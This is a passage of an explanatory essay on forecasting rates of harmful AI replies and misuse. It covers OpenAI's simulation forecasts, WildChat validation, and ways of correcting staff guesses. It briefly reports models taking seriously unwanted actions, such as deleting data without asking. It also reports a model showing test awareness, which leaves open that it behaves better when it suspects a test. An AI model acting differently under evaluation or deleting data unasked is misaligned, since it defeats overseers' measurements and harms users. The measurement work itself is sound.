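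This average is better than one might expect from conversations that people chose to share in 2023 and 2024, but individual estimates can be much worse. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested five OpenAI models on WildChat and found that 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most tied to work with tools and long tasks. WildChat contains little such work, since about two-thirds of the conversations they used had at most two user messages and 3% were a single greeting.

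Evaluators outside OpenAI usually can't see a model's reasoning. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for the categories that depend on it rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, though the difference could be due to chance.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging the replies. For the 11 models that also appeared in results from Petri, Anthropic's testing tool, the WildChat and Petri rankings were almost identical. This supports using WildChat to rank models, but it can't show how often another company's model fails in real use, because only that company has the traffic to check. The researchers note that the judge may favour OpenAI's models. They got nearly the same ranking with a different judge, but it was also an OpenAI model.

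### Later forecasts

Later traffic should have provided another test of the forecasts OpenAI published for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. But in July, OpenAI said it had changed its simulation too much to compare those forecasts fairly with the measured rates.

In July, OpenAI forecast 8.6 harassing replies per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, down from the 56 it had forecast for the previous model, GPT-5.5. But when it compared the two models in the same simulation, the only significant changes in disallowed content were more sexual content and fewer bad replies about mental health. Most of the apparent sixfold drop in harassment therefore probably comes from a change in how OpenAI measured it.

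A rougher check used a simulation of employees' coding sessions, which predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI reports seeing increases of similar size when it monitored the model's real use inside the company.

In September, OpenAI simulated 54,218 internal coding tasks and forecast that GPT-6 Astra would behave better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitor flagged 34 serious actions by Astra and 73 by Sol. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. If Astra behaves better when it suspects a test, the forecast is too optimistic. OpenAI found a similar improvement after excluding tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned a possible test, but the remaining tasks could include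 some where a model suspected one without writing it down.

### Whether the forecasts were too high for the rarest failures

If the simulation had the same fault as survey respondents, its forecasts for the rarest failures would be far too high. For GPT-5.4, 12 of the 20 forecasts were too low, seven were too high and one matched the measured rate. Among the five failures with the lowest measured rates, three forecasts were too high and two were too low.

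Choosing the five lowest measured rates makes overestimates more likely to turn up, because some of those rates may be that low only by chance. Choosing the five lowest forecasts has the opposite bias. Two of those forecasts were too high and three were too low. Neither selection shows the survey pattern.

All 20 categories together provide a stronger test. At rates this small, log-odds are almost equal to the logarithm of the rate, so the weight g in the rescaling model is the slope of a line relating the logarithm of the estimate to the logarithm of the true rate. In the surveys, g was about 0.5 for Marghetis and colleagues' respondents and about 0.25 for YouGov's. Fitting the same line to the 20 forecasts gives a slope of 0.95, with a standard error of about 0.12. The forecasts were about a third too low on average, but they weren't pulled toward middling values.

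Someone who correctly perceived the true rate of extremist replies, 4.6 per 100,000, but hedged with a g of 0.5 and a typical value of 50% would guess about 670 per 100,000, which is too high by a factor of nearly 150. The simulation's forecast of 1.3 per 100,000 was also poor, but it was too low by a factor of only 3.5.

The simulation does hedge very slightly. To avoid forecasts of exactly zero, the researchers add half a failure to each count and one reply to the total:

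forecast = (failures + ½) / (replies + 1)

This is a weighted average of the observed rate and 50%, with the 50% given the weight of a single reply. With two failures in 200,000 replies, it raises the forecast from 1.0 to 1.25 per 100,000. A person who hedges does something similar but gives the typical value far more weight.

The study doesn't show how much weight OpenAI's staff would give it. The company could find out with fairly little effort by asking them to write down a guess for each category before the next release, then scoring the guesses against the same measured rates.

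## Applying the survey correction to estimates of AI misuse

The rescaling model predicts what people will say from the true share, so solving it for the true share should turn a guess back into a rate. As before, g is the weight people give to what they perceive and m is the share they consider typical. The inverted formula is

logit(truth) = [logit(estimate) − (1 − g) × logit(m)] / g

Suppose a developer's employee guesses that 1% of conversations contain a harmful request. The log-odds of 1% are −4.595. If m is 50%, its log-odds are zero, so the correction divides the log-odds of the guess by g. With g = 0.5, the result is −9.19, which is a rate of about 0.01%. The table shows the results for other values of g and m.

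| Weight (g) | Typical value (m) | Corrected rate for a guess of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 50% | 0.32% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.01% |
| 0.32 | 50% | 0.00006% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 0.09% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 9.3% |

Two people in the sample of Marghetis and colleagues had weights of 0.8 and 0.32. If both guessed 1%, their corrected rates would differ by a factor of about 5,500.

The typical value is a bigger problem because it determines whether the formula lowers or raises the guess. Hedging pulls a guess toward whatever the person considers typical. A guess of 1% stays at 1% if the person considers 1% typical. If they consider 0.1% typical, they must have perceived a much higher rate and toned it down, so the formula raises the guess to 9.3%. Employees who deal every week with figures like OpenAI's 0.15% may well consider a rate near that typical. Without knowing what rate they consider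 typical, we can't tell whether to correct their guesses up or down.

Surveys offer little help with this. Marghetis and colleagues' statistical model yields a typical value for each respondent, but they left these values out of their analysis to save space. *Robust recalibration of aggregate probability forecasts using meta-beliefs* (Peker and Wilkening, 2022) describes a similar difficulty with forecasts of yes-or-no events. The average of many people's forecasts is often too close to 50%, and moving it further away often makes it more accurate. But if the forecasters share a biased starting point, doing so can add to the error. Peker and Wilkening therefore estimate the starting point before correcting the average.

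The formula also magnifies imprecision in people's guesses, because it divides by g. Few people could say whether they mean 1% or 2%, but with g = 0.5 and m = 50%, a guess of 2% becomes 0.04%, four times the result for a guess of 1%. With g = 0.25, roughly what YouGov's averages imply, the result for 2% is about 17 times the result for 1%.

### Corrections that don't add up

Suppose the employee divides harmful requests into ten kinds and guesses 0.1% for each, which still makes 1% in total. With g = 0.5 and m = 50%, the formula turns each 0.1% into 0.0001%, so the ten kinds together come to 0.001%, whereas applying the formula to the 1% total gave 0.01%. The corrected prevalence therefore depends on how finely the policy divides up harm, even when users' requests are the same.

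Kadane and Fischhoff (2013), in *A cautionary note on global recalibration*, prove that a correction based only on the stated probability can't keep probabilities consistent unless it leaves them all unchanged. If someone gives a 20% chance to each of five outcomes, exactly one of which must happen, a correction that changes 20% to another number changes all five, and they no longer add up to 100%. The same argument works for any number of equally likely outcomes. It also applies to shares of traffic, which must add up to 100% too.

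The proof assumes the original numbers were consistent, and survey guesses often aren't. The average guesses for Christians, Jews and Muslims in YouGov's 2022 survey add up to 115% of adults. Kadane and Fischhoff accept that a correction might make numbers like these more useful. Their proof also doesn't rule out corrections that depend on the subject. For example, a forecaster who predicts rain too often can lower an 80% chance of rain to 70% and raise the 20% chance of a dry day to 30%. A developer correcting its staff's guesses would probably need to know at least what each guess was about.

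### Four conditions for transfer

A correction fitted to surveys could work for AI traffic only if four conditions are met. Someone must know the true rates for some categories, and the fitted values of g and m must hold for other people and topics. The rates must also lie in the range the surveys covered, and the number being corrected must be a guess.

Developers can partly meet the first condition by drawing a random sample of requests, having people label it under a written policy, and calculating a rate for each kind of request that a reader can recognise. This doesn't work for harmful requests that look honest, such as a fraudster's request for a polite email. Outside evaluators mostly can't meet the condition because they have no private traffic to sample.

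The second condition looks much less likely to hold. With m at 50%, g was about 0.5 for Marghetis and colleagues' respondents, about 0.25 for YouGov's and about 0.10 for people guessing the share of toxic Reddit accounts. Applied to a guess of 1%, the first value gives one harmful conversation in about 10,000 and the second gives one in about 100 million. The third, from the group judging the behavior closest to AI misuse, gives one in 90 billion billion, which would effectively mean that nobody has ever misused a chatbot.

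Kadane and Fischhoff give a reason to expect such instability. In a common experiment, people choose between two answers and state how likely they are to be right. They tend to be overconfident when the questions are hard (about 60% correct) and underconfident when they are easy (about 80% correct). People may expect medium difficulty and not adjust enough. A correction fitted on the hard questions and applied to the easy ones would lower confidence that was already too low. Kadane and Fischhoff conclude that a correction requires the same conditions as the study that revealed the error. A member of the public answering an online poll about religion is in very different conditions from an employee answering a manager's question about fraud.

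The smallest group in Marghetis and colleagues' survey made up 0.1% of the population. Many of the failures that OpenAI measured for GPT-5.4 are rarer than that. Extremist replies, for example, occurred in less than 0.005% of cases. The formula is already inaccurate at the bottom of the surveyed range. With the values that match the survey's fitted curve (g of about 0.50 and m of about 41%), it converts the average guess of 5.0% for Pakistani Americans to 0.4%, which is four times the true share.

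The fourth condition is the easiest to check, because one can ask people where their number came from. Ignoring it can cause large errors. OpenAI calculated its 0.15% from conversations, so there was no hedging to correct, but the formula with g = 0.5 and m = 50% would still cut it to about 0.0002%. Many numbers that staff quote are probably between a guess and a count. For example, an employee might remember a figure from a dashboard and double it to allow for what the classifier misses, and no single value of g describes an answer like that.

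### No census of misuse

All of these problems would be easier to solve if there were a census of AI misuse. A census counts one population using one set of definitions, and gives an answer that researchers broadly agree on. Sources differ on whether 0.6% or 0.8% of American adults are transgender, but none give a figure as high as 6%. The share of AI requests that are harmful depends on the provider, its policy, the classifier threshold and the unit of counting. Changing any of these changes what is being measured, so two different figures can both be right.

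For example, an employee guesses that 1% of conversations break the fraud policy. The company's classifier measures a rate of 0.05% with a strict threshold and 0.5% with a looser one. With m at 50%, the employee's g is 0.60 using the strict threshold and 0.87 using the looser one. The same employee then guesses 0.2% for a new kind of misuse that has no classifier yet. Correcting this guess gives 0.003% with the first value of g and 0.08% with the second. The tenfold difference between the measured fraud rates has grown to more than twentyfold in the corrected rates for the new misuse, which neither threshold was designed to measure.

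A developer could reduce this problem by asking employees a narrower question, such as how many of last week's conversations on one product broke one section of the policy, as judged by two trained reviewers. Because that question has a definite answer, the developer could fit a correction to employees' guesses. But the correction would apply only to that company and policy, and perhaps only to that season. Employees may also struggle to keep the exact definition in mind, as people guessing the share of toxic Reddit accounts perhaps did.

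People who misuse AI can also change their behavior in response to measurement. Counting left-handed people doesn't change which hand they use, but someone whose account is banned can reword the request or move to another model. Suppose requests for help with fraud stay at 0.1% of conversations, while better disguises cut the share that the classifier catches from 80% to 40%. Ignoring false alarms, the measured rate falls from 0.08% to 0.04%. Staff who keep giving the same guess would then appear to overestimate by twice as large a factor, so a refitted correction would lower their guesses further when the classifier is missing more.

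This dependence on people's choices is known to limit expert judgement. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) reviews methods for getting numbers from specialists when data are lacking. It notes that there may be no experts at predicting outcomes that depend heavily on behaviour.

### How other fields calibrate experts

Risk analysts have long had to ask experts for figures that nobody can measure directly, such as how often a volcano will erupt or how poisonous a new substance is to people. One established way to test those experts is the classical model, which Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed in 1988. Alongside the real questions, the analyst asks calibration questions (also called seed questions). The analyst knows the answers to these or will soon learn them, but the experts don't know them.

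For each question, the expert gives a median and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. Over ten questions, about one true value should fall outside the range. An expert whose ranges meet this standard has a 7% chance of three or more values falling outside, but only a 1% chance of four or more and a 0.2% chance of five or more. Cooke's method uses a probability of this kind as an accuracy score and multiplies it by a second score that rewards narrow ranges. Experts with higher scores get more weight in the combined answer, and those below a cut-off get none.

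A job title is little guarantee of accuracy. Colson and Cooke analysed 33 studies with 322 experts, only 87 of whom had an accuracy score above 0.05. In a study of invasive species in the North American Great Lakes, nine specialists' scores ranged from a few billionths to 0.45, and the method gave no weight to seven of them.

In 26 of the 33 studies, the weighted combination did better than an equal-weight average on questions that hadn't been used to set the weights. However, Cooke is not a neutral judge of his own method. The tests also used other calibration questions rather than the questions the studies were meant to answer, whose true answers never became available in any of the studies.

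This evidence supports testing experts but not correcting their numbers. Colson and Cooke warn that the word "calibration" misleads people into thinking that analysts adjust experts' answers as they would adjust an instrument. Analysts use the classical model only to choose whose answers count. If every employee overestimates fraud tenfold, analysts will select the employees with the best ranges, and those employees' combined answer will probably still be far too high. In the Great Lakes study, the weighted and unweighted combinations gave similar median estimates, and the main benefit of weighting was a narrower range.

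Questions used to calibrate experts have to come from the experts' own field. Specialists do no better than anyone else on almanac questions such as the population of Venice, and their results on those questions don't predict how well they do in their own subject. So an analyst who asked AI company staff to guess the sizes of 24 population groups could calculate g for each person, but couldn't assume that the same value applied to that person's guesses about misuse.

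#### How many questions it takes

Estimates of how many calibration questions an analyst needs vary widely. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites one researcher who says the number is probably more than ten, and two others who calculate that detecting a 0.1 difference in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. Few employees would be willing to make that many judgements.

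Related questions make matters worse. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, points out that calibration questions often share a cause, as when they ask about the same indicator in several regions. One unusual event can then make an expert wrong on all of them at once. In three social science studies, he estimates that sets of 18 to 21 questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. In his model, if every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, even an unlimited number carries no more information than about 15 independent ones.

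Rates of harmful requests would probably be related in this way if a developer measured them all with the same classifier. If the classifier missed half of the harmful requests in every category, each measured rate would be half the true rate, and staff who guessed perfectly would seem to overestimate every category by a factor of two. Twenty such comparisons would look like strong evidence that staff guesses are biased, although they would all reflect the same fault in the classifier.

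#### Methods that do change the numbers

Some methods correct experts' estimates. The review *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (2021) describes a technique that fits a statistical model of an expert's biases to past estimates whose true values are now known, then uses the model to adjust the expert's new estimates. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (Han and Budescu, 2022) extends correction from single probabilities to whole distributions using one adjustable number, so a developer could in principle correct an employee's range as well as their best guess.

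These methods need a track record, and most employees won't have one. *Probability aggregation in time-series* (2014) found it very difficult to estimate individual forecasters' biases because most of them had made only one prediction per problem. It suggests linking people by self-reported expertise, so that answers from similar people can help estimate the bias of someone who has given few. A developer could do the same with job roles. But a correction based on past forecasters works only if future ones resemble them, and they may not if a safety team doubles in size within a year or starts to rely on a new monitoring tool.

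### Job role and time spent on flagged cases

Survey researchers often try to predict people's errors from their education, age or ethnicity. AI company staff vary less in education than the public does, and their guesses probably depend more on what they read at work. Job role and the share of their reading that is flagged cases are therefore the obvious predictors to try.

For a rough idea of what to expect from the second one, suppose the true rate is 0.1%, a third of the flagged conversations are harmful, and employees take everything they read at face value.

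| Share of reading that is flagged | Apparent rate of harmful conversations |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| 1% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 3.4% |
| 90% | 30% |

Raising the share of flagged cases in an employee's reading from none to a tenth raises the apparent rate of harmful requests 34-fold, while going from a tenth to nine-tenths raises it only about ninefold more. If this is right, whether an employee reads flagged cases at all matters more than how many hours they spend on them. But staff know that software selected these cases and may discount them heavily, which could make the real effect much smaller.

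There is no well-known survey of AI company staff, so the evidence for these predictors comes from other groups, and it is mixed. Time spent on Reddit didn't predict how well people guessed the share of toxic accounts. In the primary care survey, fully qualified doctors were more accurate than doctors in training about breast cancer but slightly less accurate about pneumonia. In Marghetis and colleagues' sample, numeracy and political knowledge weakly predicted hedging, and no demographic measure predicted it significantly.

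Seniority may also be a poor guide. Colson and Cooke describe a review of six expert panels in which specialists ranked colleagues higher if they had more years of experience and more publications, but the rankings didn't match who gave the best answers. A company that trusts its most senior investigator's estimate of misuse could be making the same mistake.

Even if job role strongly affected staff's estimates of misuse, it would explain only how the estimates differ between groups, not the error all the groups share. The same is true of the predictors in the surveys.

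### What does carry over

Survey research is more useful for improving the questions developers ask than for correcting the answers. It suggests that unaided guesses about anything rare are unreliable, since Americans guess nearly the same size for a group of 2% as for one of 6%. A developer that sees "about 1%" in a draft risk report therefore has good reason to ask whether the figure came from a count or a guess.

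Surveys also suggest that guesses about misuse need a finer scale than percentages. In both of the international polls that Landy and colleagues analysed, respondents had to say how many out of every 100 people belonged to a group. The smallest whole-number answer above zero was therefore 1%, which is far too high for most kinds of misuse. Someone estimating cases per 100,000 conversations can answer "20" instead of 0.02%.

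This format is unlikely to make staff better informed. When YouGov explained percentages as numbers of people, guesses fell for small and large groups alike, and the average error grew. Lower guesses would improve estimates of misuse only if staff currently guess too high. The scale can also influence answers. Kadane and Fischhoff cite research showing that people's numbers depend on the range they expect to use and on whether the scale has decimals. Someone asked about cases per 100,000 may say 50 because it sounds modest. A correction fitted to percentages would then be wrong for answers in the new format.

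The most valuable method to borrow is comparison with neutral cases. Landy and colleagues argue that fear or news coverage can explain only the part of an error that remains after allowing for hedging. In Marghetis and colleagues' data, respondents guessed 10.6% for Muslims, when the model predicted 8.1% from hedging alone, and 25% for people who have served in the armed forces, when the model predicted 20%. In both cases, the odds implied by the guess are about a third higher than predicted. By itself, the excess for Muslims looks like a sign of fear, but if fear explains it, something else must explain the equally large excess for veterans.

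A developer could make the same comparison by asking staff to estimate the share of requests about fraud and the share about an equally rare but harmless subject, such as clock repair. If staff overestimate both by the same factor, they are probably hedging. If they overestimate only fraud, the likely causes are worry, news coverage or time spent reading flagged cases.

It is also unclear how much a wrong estimate affects decisions. Landy and colleagues leave open whether people act on the number they state or on the impression behind it. An employee who says 1% of requests are harmful, but senses that they are much rarer, may already be setting classifier thresholds sensibly.

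### A study of staff estimates

To test whether a correction works for its own staff, a developer could first measure how common about 30 categories are in a random sample of 100,000 recent conversations. Half the categories would be harmful, and each would be paired with a neutral one of similar frequency, such as wedding speeches or houseplant care. The rates should range from about 0.05% to 5%, because a line fitted to categories of nearly equal size would have no reliable slope.

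One reviewer reading 200 conversations a day would need 500 working days to read the sample once. That is expensive, but a large company could afford it. A category that makes up 0.05% of conversations would yield about 50 cases, with a margin of error of roughly ±28% from chance alone, which is small compared with the tenfold errors the study is meant to detect. Rarer categories would need a larger sample and a classifier to search it, which would bring back the problem of false alarms.

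Before anyone outside the measuring team sees the results, reviewers, red teamers, product staff and researchers would guess each category's rate per 100,000 conversations and give a 90% range. They would also say how much of their reading consists of flagged cases and note any category for which they remember a real figure, so that those figures could be analysed separately. Asking what rate they would expect for a category they knew nothing about would also be useful, as a direct but imperfect measure of the typical value.

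For each role, the researchers would then fit

log-odds(guess) = shift + slope × log-odds(measured rate) + extra

where the extra term applies only to harmful categories. The slope plays the part of g. The shift combines the typical value with any general tendency to guess high or low, and a correction doesn't need to separate the two. The extra term shows how much more staff overestimate harmful categories than neutral ones. To correct a guess, one subtracts the shift and the extra term from its log-odds, then divides by the slope.

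Suppose reviewers turn out to have a slope of 0.6, a shift of −1.0 and an extra term of 0.5. When they guess 1% for a harmful category, the corrected log-odds are (−4.595 + 1.0 − 0.5)/0.6, or −6.8, which is 0.11%. If product staff have a slope of 0.9, the same shift and no extra term, their guess of 1% becomes 1.8%. The same answer would then need to come down for one group and go up for the other. (These values are invented.)

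The number of categories would limit the study's precision more than the number of staff. Colleagues are likely to make the same mistakes about the same category, so surveying more staff wouldn't average those mistakes away. If a role's average guesses typically differ from the line by a factor of two, 20 categories spread evenly over the range would give the slope to within roughly ±0.25. With an estimated slope of 0.6, the true slope could then be as low as 0.35 or as high as 0.85.

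The researchers should test the correction on categories they didn't use to fit it, for example by fitting it on 20 of the 30 and predicting the other ten. Its predictions should be more accurate than both the raw guesses and the average measured rate of the 20 fitted categories, which the company could use without surveying staff. A harder test would leave out a whole family of misuse, such as all the hacking categories, because a developer most needs a correction for kinds of misuse it hasn't measured. OpenAI's correction for hard prompts failed badly for non-violent wrongdoing, and only a comparison with later traffic revealed the failure.

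A good result on this test would probably overstate how well the correction works, because the study can include only the kinds of misuse that reviewers recognise when they read a conversation. Staff may be much worse at estimating how common unrecognised kinds are, and a developer can't check those estimates.

The study could also test feedback, a simpler remedy than correction. Kadane and Fischhoff think it is better to help people give accurate numbers, through prompt and unambiguous feedback, than to correct bad ones afterwards. The researchers could show half the staff the measured rates for the first 20 categories before they guess the remaining ten, and apply the fitted correction to the other half's guesses. If the guesses from the staff who saw the rates were more accurate than the corrected ones, the company would do better to publish its counts internally than to adjust guesses.
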